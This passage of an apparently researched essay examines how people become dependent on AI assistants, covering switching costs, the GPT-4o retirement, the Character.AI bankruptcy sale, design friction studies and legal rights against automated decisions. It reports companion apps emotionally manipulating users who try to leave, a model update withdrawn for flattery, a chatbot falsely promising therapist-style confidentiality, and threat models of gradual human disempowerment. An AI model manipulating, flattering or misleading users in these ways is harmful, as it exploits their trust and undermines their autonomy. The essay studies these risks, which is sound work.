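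*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people would prefer that a popular product did not exist. Economists usually measure a product's value by asking how much someone would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. By that measure, college students benefited from TikTok and Instagram, but part of the benefit was avoiding being left out, a harm the products themselves create. In the 2023 version of the paper, students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for other students to leave too. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*.

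The analysts could be asked the same two questions. Each might want a large payment to be the only one giving up the assistant while the quota stayed at four, but prefer that the whole office gave it up and the quota fell. Evidence about social media can't show whether the analysts would answer this way. Most of Kemp's respondents who used AI for writing thought it made them more productive, and many may be glad to have it. If claimants also get their money sooner because analysts work faster, the tool may do more good than harm even if every analyst would prefer that the office didn't use it.

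### What a user leaves behind

The analyst is also tied to one particular assistant. It may have stored her company's abbreviations and the outcomes of earlier cases. She has adjusted its tone and given it standing instructions. It has access to her email, her calendar and the claims database, and it may be the only product her employer has approved for that access. She has learned how to phrase requests and what mistakes it tends to make. If she switches to a rival, she may be worse at spotting errors at first, because she won't yet know which ones to expect.

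Downloading the analyst's data would reduce only some of these difficulties. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, cites research in which Engels argues that people who can't take their data with them have less power to negotiate when a service changes its price or terms. A file of old conversations could help a new assistant pick up where the old one stopped, but it would not transfer the analyst's habits or her employer's approval.

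Switching costs let a provider raise its price or worsen its service to some extent without losing users. If leaving would cost a user *S*, and she expects to use an assistant for another *T* months, the provider can charge her up to *S*/*T* more a month than an equally good rival before switching is worthwhile for her. If moving would take $600 worth of her time and she expects two more years of use, the provider can charge $25 more a month. Companies may compete for this future income by charging new users very little, so she might not lose overall, but she has to predict the later price when she signs up. Someone who never wanted an assistant gets no introductory bargain if a company bundles one into software they already need. This is the complaint in the Copilot subscription cases against Microsoft.

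Many of these burdens matter less to someone who wants to stop using AI altogether. If she writes every report herself, for example, she doesn't need good prompts. The burdens matter mainly because they leave people who still want an assistant exposed to one company's decisions. The blog post *Why is it a bad thing to be dependent on LLMs?* lists price rises and worsening products among the reasons for concern, and adds that "the harms are anticipated as much as they are actual". Political philosophers have long argued over whether a harm that may never happen already makes someone less free.

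### Power that a provider may never use

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is plainly unfree even if the master leaves him alone, because the master could interfere whenever he liked and nothing would stop him. Pettit therefore rejects the view that freedom means only that nobody interferes with you. He uses *domination* to mean living under another's power to interfere when nothing forces them to take your interests into account. The political theorist Frank Lovett argues that the more a person would lose by ending a relationship, the more such power dominates her.

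On this view, the visually impaired man who finds his way around the city with an assistant could be less free even if the company never lets him down, because it could withdraw the service or triple its price at will and he couldn't manage without it. *Social Assistive Robotics* makes a similar point about robots that help people with daily life. Ethical debate has mostly asked whether such a robot might coerce its user or weaken her ability to direct her own actions, and has neglected the power relations surrounding the user and the robot.

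Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that the power to interfere reduces people's freedom only to the extent that it is likely to be used. If a company would badly damage its reputation by abandoning blind customers, its power to do so reduces their freedom very little. Pettit would answer that people who depend on someone's goodwill have to keep earning it, as a slave must flatter his master. That argument doesn't fit software well, because a company with a billion users neither notices nor cares whether one of them is deferential. But blind customers still can't plan their lives with confidence if the company may abandon them, and they have no say in whether it does.

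Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes a personalised AI advisor that would help users decide by their own values instead of values built into the system. It would reason with them and point out where their stated values, the values they hope to acquire and their actual behaviour conflict. Lang argues that taking part in the reasoning should protect users from having their values hijacked.

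The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) that powerful people could use such advisors to manipulate their users. He follows the political theorist Judith Shklar, who held that liberal societies should prioritize preventing the worst abuses over achieving the greatest good. He also doubts that user and advisor would reason as equals. If a user denies valuing something, the advisor can cite 132 earlier occasions when she felt otherwise, and she may find that hard to resist even when she is right. He also fears that personal advice will turn political injustices into problems for each user to work on alone.

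*Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (Lang, 2025) replies that a properly built advisor would take information only from its user, so outsiders could influence it only through the basic assumptions about logic, evidence and changing values that it needs to work. Lang also thinks overwhelming evidence should be hard to resist, as it would be if thirty friends and relatives told a user the same thing or she found the pattern in her own journals. He agrees that preventing domination comes first and that the public should be able to contest the norms these advisors follow. But he would not have an advisor push civic commitments that its user doesn't share, because the advisor would then no longer be personalised.

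Lang treats making companies comply as a separate matter, but for Pettit it is central. A company that restricts the advisor to its user's information today could lift the restriction in the next update. The comparison with journals also fails when she wants to leave, because she owns her journals but the company holds the record of those 132 occasions. The more complete that record is, the more she loses by going elsewhere.

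Robert Taylor argues in *Exit Left* (2017) that competition can remove domination, because someone who can leave easily has little to fear from the other party. If several companies offer equally good assistants and the analyst can easily switch between them, none of them can raise her price at will. Competition is a good answer to the problem of one powerful provider, but it does nothing about her quota, because the companies all sell assistants and she wants to work without one. This reflects Illich's distinction between the dominance of a brand and the dominance of a type of product.

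Regulation can go further by checking a company's power even over users who cannot leave, much as licensing and the courts protect patients who could never operate on themselves. A law could require long notice before a service ends, limit price rises or give users somewhere to appeal. If such rules worked, the man could be free in Pettit's sense without any alternative to his assistant. He would depend on the regulator instead, and would need some way to hold it to account.

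### Exit, voice and GPT-4o

Customers who dislike a change can leave or complain, which the economist Albert Hirschman called *exit* and *voice* in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A company has more reason to listen to customers who might leave, but if leaving is very easy, those who care most about quality may go first, and the company then stops hearing their complaints. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites research in which collective protest was more likely when a platform made decisions alone, gave users few ways to be heard and was hard to leave.

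On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for the previous 451 days, with GPT-5, and removed most users' access to the old model. Protests under the hashtag #Keep4o began within hours, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users. From September, however, ChatGPT could switch a conversation on a sensitive or emotional subject to another model partway through, regardless of which model the user had selected. In late January 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Business and education customers could keep it inside their customised versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

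Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 13 percent described dependence on the model for work, about 27 percent described an emotional bond with it, and 6 percent described both. Some users had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building routines around its output. One person who used it in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". Others objected most to having no choice. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate. We can learn from the posts what the loss was like for the people it hurt most, but little about how many others barely noticed.

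Wu collected a larger set, 61,846 original posts up to March 2026, and concludes that a newer version can be the technical successor to an old one without replacing it for the people who used it. Because the posts came from a hashtag, the sample again favored people who wanted the old model back. Even so, the conclusion fits what is known about switching costs, since a user can lose habits and expectations without changing provider.

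OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It said that by January newer models let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, that may still be hundreds of thousands of people, and the share would probably have been higher if free users could have chosen it. There were also reasons to retire the model. OpenAI had withdrawn one update to it in April 2025 for flattering users too much, and considered GPT-5 less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance.

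Users' protests therefore worked in August and failed in February, when OpenAI had a better case. Pettit's objection would apply to both decisions, even if both were right. OpenAI brought the model back in August because it chose to listen to users, and nothing obliged it to.

### Character.AI changes hands

A provider can also lose control of its own service. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the company's platform, at more than $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Both sales still need court approval, and a hearing is scheduled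 for December 7 and 8.

The company says that accounts, characters and chat histories will move with the platform so that people can keep using it without interruption, but that under-18s' accounts will not transfer. For an adult attached to a character, this is much better than a shutdown, but a company she has never dealt with will hold her conversations. The terms of the sale depended on a court order to move users' chats without asking for their consent again (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*), and promises about the chats' privacy would end when the sale closed.

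Forty-two attorneys general moved to block Character.AI's bankruptcy sale over children's privacy, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). By their count, the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Smirks and Pangs had existed for a day when Character.AI put it forward as the opening bidder, and the company named the investment firm behind it only after the judge made that a condition. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) notes that a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist had promised testers that whatever they shared "stays just between you and me". Quitting the app would not let a user who had believed that promise take back what she had already shared.

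### Apps that discourage goodbyes

On a much smaller scale, some companion apps pressure users to stay when they try to end a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. The model said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers checked whether the companion's reply used emotional manipulation to prolong the conversation. Such a reply might suggest that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something the user would miss, or describe the companion grabbing the user by the arm.

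| App | Farewells that met with emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37 percent is the average for the first five apps. Flourish is a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legally stated social purpose. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave, but one app isn't enough evidence to attribute this to its legal form or purpose.

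To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average. When the companion said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Four other tactics kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, helped explain why people stayed. Among those who sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 percent answered politely, as they might have with a person.

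The messages delayed people by only a minute or so, which is far from making them unable to stop. The participants had used the companion for fifteen minutes, were paid to take part, and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year might find the same message much harder to ignore, or might have learned to ignore it. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to give up the app, so a company that delays users this way may lose them as customers. These tactics are better evidence that companies' interests can conflict with a user's wish to leave than that users are trapped.

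### When an organisation can no longer switch off

An organisation can have the same problem as the analyst on a larger scale. Suppose her company has the right to cancel its contract with the AI provider at a month's notice. Its ten analysts each write four reports a week, and a report takes one hour with the assistant and eight without it. Cancelling would add 280 hours of work a week, enough for seven more full-time staff. If all ten analysts relearned the work well enough to write a report in four hours, the company would still need three more people. In practice, it can cancel only if it can find and train the extra staff before unpaid claims pile up.

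Organisations can recover, as the accountants did after their employer withdrew their software. A company may find this harder if the people who knew the work have retired and nobody has trained successors. It may also face competitors who kept their assistants and can charge less, just as the analyst has colleagues who can still write four reports.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider what would have to happen for a whole society to reach this position permanently. They define *permanent human disempowerment* as humanity losing meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way to regain it. People could still be alive and even prosperous. Dependence could build up without a disaster, through many ordinary decisions to hand over authority. But they stress that delegation alone is not enough, because people may keep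 real decision rights, workable replacements and institutions able to change the arrangement. An argument for permanent loss has to explain how each of these would fail. They offer a way to examine such arguments but do not estimate how likely the outcome is.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people influence beyond their legal rights, since they can strike, refuse to serve or spend their money elsewhere. If AI systems take over most of this work, that influence shrinks even if everyone keeps the vote. The losses could also reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to shape the laws that might have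 protected workers.

Voters might then keep the legal authority to switch the systems off long after it had become impractical to use. If tax collection, hospitals and food distribution all ran on AI and few people remembered how to run them without it, an order to stop would hurt the voters who gave it. A government could be reluctant to keep enough trained people in reserve, because a rival that didn't would save money.

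The weakest part of this argument is the step from not being needed to having no influence. Retired people in many democracies do little paid work but have a great deal of political power, because politicians need their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that retired people live in states that still depend on everyone else's work. Nobody has seen a democracy that depends on almost no one's work, so history can't settle the matter. The claim about switching off is easier to check. A tax office could process one week's returns each year without AI to learn how many people that takes and whether it still has them.

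## Designing assistants so that users can still do without them

Designers can build into an assistant some of the protection that a tax office has to organise for itself when it works without AI for one week a year. They can make users think before an answer appears, have the assistant give hints instead of finished work, or let people switch it off for good. These measures protect different things people need to be able to stop using an assistant in practice, and nearly all of them require extra time or effort from users. Researchers have tested only a few of them by measuring what people can do afterwards without help.

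### Thinking before the answer appears

A designer could protect the analyst's judgement by hiding the assistant's view of a claim until the analyst has written down her own. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, an interruption at the moment of decision that makes it harder to choose without thinking. Doctors used such interruptions before AI, including checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

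In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

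| | No AI | AI advice shown at once | AI advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing its advice, but they made no difference to accuracy across all the questions. The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people decide first over the other two.

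The more people liked and trusted a version, the worse they did when its advice was wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from forcing than others did, yet they were the ones who liked it less than ordinary advice. A company that chose designs by user preference could easily drop the one that helped users most.

Later results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks, along with the drafts based on them. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error. One group identified the assumptions behind each plan, a second answered "what if" questions about changing a step, a third did both, and a control group did neither. People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, but the difference was statistically significant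 only against the "what if" group. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that any of these exercises works better than no exercise. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although that group accepted the most errors.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that forcing can even worsen automation bias. It also mentions alert fatigue, in which doctors who see too many warnings begin to ignore them.

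Making an assistant's work easier to check may be more effective than making checks compulsory. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task from scratch. This fits the earlier formula for when a check is worth the effort. Linking each sentence of a draft to the page of the file it is based on might help the analyst more than a prompt to confirm that she is sure.

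### Friction while writing

Forcing functions are harder to design for writing, which often has no single right answer to commit to. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tried six kinds of friction on 24 people writing short paragraphs. One chatbot rejected prompts of fewer than 20 words and kept its replies to about half the length of the prompt. Another replied only with questions. A third blurred its answer unless the user held down four keys at once.

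All six kinds of friction made people feel more strongly that the writing was theirs. People later recalled 88 percent of what they had written alone, 38 percent of what they had written with an ordinary chatbot and about 78 percent of what they had written with one that only asked questions. But with every kind of friction, writing took longer on average than it did without AI. One participant thought it was "not a good trade-off" to supply 100 words and get 50 back. Another padded prompts with strings of repeated letters to reach the minimum length, which defeated the purpose because it took effort but no thought.

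In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), Su, Rimell and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, tested a more flexible design with 398 people writing an essay on the four-day week. Their chatbot starts out as a tutor and offers to write text only once the user's draft contains a position and an argument for it. With this chatbot, 27 percent of the text in the finished essays matched the AI's wording, compared with 47 percent with an ordinary chatbot. People with the restricted chatbot sent more than twice as many messages and reported more effort. They spent longer on the essay but less time on a second task, finding errors in short passages without AI, so their total time was not significantly different. Fewer than half of those who unlocked the writing feature used it.

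The requirement to take a position may not explain this result. Another group also started with the tutor but got the writing feature after a set delay, whatever they had written, and their essays contained just as little AI text. That comparison is weak, because about a third of the group never received the feature, in some cases due to a faulty timer, and the researchers recruited the group separately. Still, the tutor may have mattered more than the lock on the writing feature. Nobody had to write a second essay alone, so the experiment can't show whether either design preserves the ability to write.

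### Giving the assistant a different job

Buijsman and colleagues often prefer to change what the assistant does. Like Bainbridge, they think people lose practice and attention when their main job is to correct a machine, so they recommend giving people and AI separate tasks that together produce a better result.

One example is a Swedish breast-screening trial in which one radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. A suspicious finding by either was enough to send the patient for more tests. The clinic saved work and found more cancers, and the radiologist still read every scan unaided. Another example is cars that nudge the steering wheel and vary the pressure in the pedal but leave the driving to the driver. Drivers of these cars reacted to events as quickly as usual, whereas people who trust a self-driving car tend to react more slowly.

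In the insurance office, the analyst could write each report herself while the assistant separately searched the file for contradictions. She would keep her skill but lose most of the time the assistant now saves her, and she could not meet a quota of four reports a week. The screening clinic avoided this problem because the AI replaced a second reader and left the first reader's work unchanged. An office where only one person handles each file has no second reader to replace. Buijsman and colleagues accept that separate roles don't suit every job, and that a coding assistant is most useful when it works on the same code as the programmer.

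Where the roles of the user and the system overlap, Buijsman and colleagues propose warnings that give the user a specific reason for doubt. Some would flag a case unlike those the system learned from, and others would point out a fact that the system ignores. For example, NarxCare, a program that American doctors use to estimate whether a patient is misusing opioids, counts painkillers that the patient bought for a pet. A warning that a vet wrote the prescription would give the doctor a reason to discount the score. The researchers expect such warnings to help but say that evidence is still lacking.

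A warning also does little good if the user can't act on it. A doctor who prescribes more than NarxCare advises risks being labelled an overprescriber, losing her licence and even being prosecuted. These risks can stop her from acting on her own judgement, even though it may be sound.

To protect users' values, Buijsman and colleagues suggest pauses that prompt reflection. Every few months, an assistant might show the analyst how often her reports have treated a gap in a claimant's memory as suspicious, and ask whether she agrees with that judgment. This would at least make a gradual change visible. They also want assistants to adapt to each user's values, which seems riskier, because if the assistant has already shifted her values, adapting to them would only reinforce the shift. There isn't much evidence for either proposal yet.

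### Hints, limits and study modes

The evidence for giving hints is better than for most measures meant to protect skill, but it comes from people who are learning. The guided tutor in the Turkish school experiment avoided most of the harm that an open chatbot caused, and chess students improved more when the platform alone decided when to help. Writing in INSEAD Knowledge, the chess researchers advise limiting help on problems that are hard but within a learner's reach and allowing it freely elsewhere. They also suggest alerts that flag an important decision without giving the answer. These rules are easier to follow in chess, where a computer can assess both the position and the player's ability. An office assistant seldom has information about what its user can do alone, which makes it hard to identify the files a trainee could handle.

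Several companies now sell guided tutors, such as OpenAI's study mode and Google's Guided Learning, which ask questions and lead a student through a problem in steps. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, half the classes used Guided Learning in about half of their lessons. Students worked two to a device, and a teacher planned and led each lesson. An outside organisation wrote and ran the tests.

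Students in the Guided Learning classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others (confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488), roughly enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile. Contractor and Reyes note that the analysis covers 1,423 of the students. Those who started out stronger gained more. Google estimates that a student one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and a student equally far below average only about 0.06. Hints may be too demanding for people who are already struggling.

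OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial with more than 300 college students. Students with study mode scored about 15 percent higher on a microeconomics exam than students who used web search without AI. The researchers found no clear difference between the two groups in neuroscience, and technical problems had cut some students' study time. OpenAI did not measure whether the gain lasted, which it says is what really matters.

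Both companies tested their own products, and neither compared its study mode with its ordinary chatbot. Their trials support using a study mode rather than no AI, at least in some subjects. The Turkish experiment, which used a different tutor, is still the better evidence on whether hints do less harm than answers. None of the three studies included people who already had a skill and wanted to keep it.

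A study mode also has to keep guiding students instead of doing their work for them. In Sierra Leone, 76 percent of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions and only 2 percent gave direct solutions, but teachers were in the room and students rarely asked for answers. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) describes how a college writing teacher working alone got a different result. Study mode refused to write the teacher's essay, but then listed arguments to choose from, supplied a thesis sentence with blanks, and rewrote the opening paragraph as an "example". One person's test can't show how often this happens, but a student in a hurry would probably copy that paragraph.

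Students can leave OpenAI's study mode for the ordinary chatbot whenever they like. In *Introducing study mode*, the company said it planned to train study mode's behaviour directly into its main models once it had learned what works best. That could help students who never think to turn study mode on, but annoy people who only want an answer.

### Practice without the assistant

People who already have a skill may only need to use it now and then to keep it. In 2013, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that constant use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand, such as when their workload was low.

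Buijsman and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, with regular sessions in which people do the task alone. They expect this to matter most where the stakes are high and the person and the AI work on the same task, but they know of no studies testing whether it works. The closest evidence is indirect. Airline pilots with more recent practice flew better by hand, and the Japanese doctors who kept working in rooms without AI showed no decline over three years. Neither study randomly assigned people to practise or not.

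If the analyst writes one report a month without the assistant, it takes her eight hours at first instead of one. The extra seven hours are about 4 percent of a 160-hour month. If she gets back to four hours a report, the extra time falls to three hours, or about 2 percent. Her employer might think that worthwhile to have staff who can work through an outage and recognise a bad draft.

The choice of exercise matters too. The pilots in the Boeing 747 simulator had more trouble with mental tasks than with hand-flying, and the analyst would likewise get little from retyping a routine report. She would do better to take a difficult file, put the facts in order herself and have a colleague read the result. A designer could help by occasionally withholding the assistant's draft until she has finished her own. She could then compare the two.

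### Switches that stay off

Someone who can work without AI may still tire of refusing it if each software update adds another assistant and another pop-up. A visible button is also a temptation for someone who is trying to stop, as it was for the chess students.

According to Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox*, version 148 of the web browser, due for release on February 24, 2026, includes a setting called "Block AI enhancements" that covers current and future generative AI features. It also blocks pop-ups promoting them, and the user's choice remains in place after updates. The features include translation, link previews, suggestions for grouping tabs, a sidebar chatbot and descriptions of images in PDF documents.

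Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox* explains that users can set each feature separately to "Available", "Enabled" or "Blocked", and can bring one back while the rest stay blocked. Firefox hides blocked features. These settings don't affect the machine learning that browsers have long used to rank or classify things, or AI that a website supplies, such as a bank's chatbot or a search engine's summaries. People who want to block features have to find the settings themselves, because the features remain available until a user blocks them.

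Mozilla says that other browsers force AI features on users, though it competes with those browsers. But some large products have made AI features laborious to refuse. When Google launched AI summaries across American search results in May 2024, it offered no setting to turn them off. Users could filter the results to show only web links, but they had to do so for each search. In 2025 Microsoft let people disable its Copilot assistant in Word, Excel and PowerPoint by clearing a checkbox, but they had to clear it separately in each program. A single switch that stays off takes much less effort for someone who has already decided not to use these features.

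Letting users move an assistant's memory helps in a different way, mainly by making it easier to switch to another assistant. In October 2025 Anthropic let paying users of its assistant, Claude, export what it had stored about them and import memories from rival products. To import, a user asks the old assistant to write out what it remembers and pastes the text into the new one. This works even if the old provider does nothing to help, but the old assistant may leave things out or get them wrong. An export could also be of some use to the analyst if she quit assistants altogether, because a list of her templates and standing instructions would remind her how she likes a report to look.

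### What developers tell their models

Developers can also try to shape how a model treats dependence in any conversation, without a special mode. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under this constitution, Claude should not foster excessive reliance on itself when that isn't in a person's real interest. Acceptable forms of reliance are "those that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but that changes if she has said she wants to improve. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about her having other people to rely on.

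This standard respects people's choices better than a rule against doing too much for them. It is hard to apply to a gradual loss, though, because the analyst might be happy to have the assistant draft any one report but not two years of them, and that question doesn't come up in any single conversation. An assistant that remembers past conversations could notice that she had not written a report herself for months and ask once whether she minded.

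OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, addresses emotional dependence more directly than other kinds. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section titled "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language or behaviour that could leave users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. This section helps lonely users more than it helps users who are losing skills such as report writing.

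A written policy doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI reported in the same month that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 97 percent of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50 percent before the update. OpenAI designed that test itself, and software graded the answers. Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues' HumanAgencyBench (2025), which scored assistants from several companies on matters such as encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user, found only low to moderate support for people's agency. Developers have since replaced the models in both tests. Tests like these also judge individual conversations, so a model could pass all of them while its users slowly lost the ability to work alone, which would only show up if someone tested the users.

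### Who can remove the friction

An adult who wants a finished report may reasonably object to a chatbot that makes her work for it. One of Chen and Gero's participants already knew what to argue and wanted supporting facts, so the chatbot's endless questions got in the way. Such friction is paternalistic when someone imposes it on a competent user for her own good, but much less so when she asks for it in advance.

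It is hard to decide how binding a limit on an assistant's help should be. INSEAD Knowledge advises organisations not to give learners unlimited control over when they get help. An analyst who could cancel a limit with one click might do so at her next deadline, but a limit that nobody could lift would be dangerous in an emergency. One compromise would be to let her cancel it at any time, with effect from the next day, and to let a colleague lift it immediately. An employer has a stronger case for requiring her to practise without the assistant, since claimants suffer if nobody in the office can spot a bad report, but it should pay for the time.

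Disabled users may have the most to lose from well-meant friction. Someone with the use of one hand could not hold down four keys at opposite ends of a keyboard, and a slow reader would struggle with text that vanishes after 15 seconds. A hint doesn't help the visually impaired man if he needs to know what a street sign says. Even Firefox's switch blocks the image descriptions in PDFs that help blind readers, though they can turn that feature back on by itself. People should be able to remove friction without proving a disability to a software company. No amount of practice would replace the help the visually impaired man gets from his navigation assistant. To stop using it, he would need another service or a human guide, which an interface can't provide.

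Companies have mixed incentives to design assistants this way. If friction makes a chatbot slower than working alone, some users will stop using it, which is good for their skills but bad for the company's sales. A competitor can also offer the same answer with less friction. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) notes that most commercial AI writing tools let users accept every suggestion at once.

But some friction increases use. Su and colleagues' participants sent more messages when they had to take a position first. Schools may prefer a product that teaches, and Mozilla advertises the ability to refuse AI as a reason to choose its browser. These incentives favour optional modes that a company can sell. They are weaker when the user is an analyst whose employer pays for the assistant and wants four reports a week. A company can also remove a study mode or an off switch in its next update,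 and users cannot prevent this unless a contract or a law requires the company to keep it.

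## Legal rights to refuse automation and reach a human

Few laws require companies to keep an off switch or a study mode. Legislators have done more for people subject to automated decisions, such as the claimants whose files the analyst handles. A claimant who objects to automation may want a person to take part in the decision, a person to talk to, or a way to avoid the technology altogether. People often confuse these, but a claimant could have any one without the others.

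| Right | What the claimant could insist on | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Not to be subject to a solely automated decision | A person takes a real part in deciding his claim | He has to file the claim through a chatbot |
| To have a human alternative | He can deal with a person | That person reads out what a model recommends |
| Not to use a technology | He can file on paper | A model reads and scores his letter |

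### Decisions that no person takes

The best-known right against automated decisions is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Laukyte (2023), in *Understanding Freedom in the Age of Machines*, quotes the relevant provision, Article 22. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a large insurance claim would probably count. A company may still automate such a decision in three situations:

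- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests;
- the person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records, which many injury claims contain.

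The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because if the analyst approves every rejection with a click, her employer can say that a human decided. Laukyte argues that a human supervisor may legitimise an automated decision without protecting anyone from it. Courts have begun to look at what the human does. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. By that standard, the analyst's approval might not count as human involvement if she no longer checks the assistant's drafts.

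The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise each company could have said the other was responsible, and the woman could not have got an explanation from either. A claimant could try the same argument about an assistant's recommendation, but it is less clear that the judgment applies when the insurer runs the tool itself and an employee reads the file.

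The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that companies must obey even if nobody complains. Laukyte describes it as a right to object, which would help only people who knew the decision was automated and had time to challenge it.

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The campaign network EDRi complained in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the new wording moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were also reluctant. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, their first compromise draft dropped the change.

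The second draft restored a smaller change. The Council of the EU's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition but adds that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Humans can make almost any insurance decision, so a strict test of necessity would leave insurers little room to use the contract exception. Under the looser test, an insurer could automate decisions its analysts can still make, and the claimant would have to ask for a human afterwards.

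The EU's Digital Omnibus is not yet law. Member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but negotiations have to wait until the European Parliament settles its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A trade union institute concluded that the Commission's package would weaken every EU worker's data protection rights (Turki, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, 2026). Uber drivers have used their right to see their data to defend themselves at work. Without such access, a person can hardly show that no human took part in a decision.

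From January 1, 2027, businesses covered by California's privacy law must generally let people opt out of automated technology in significant decisions about financial services, housing, education, work and healthcare. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, examines it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. She must do more than sign off on the output, but she could meet this standard without being able to decide the case unaided.

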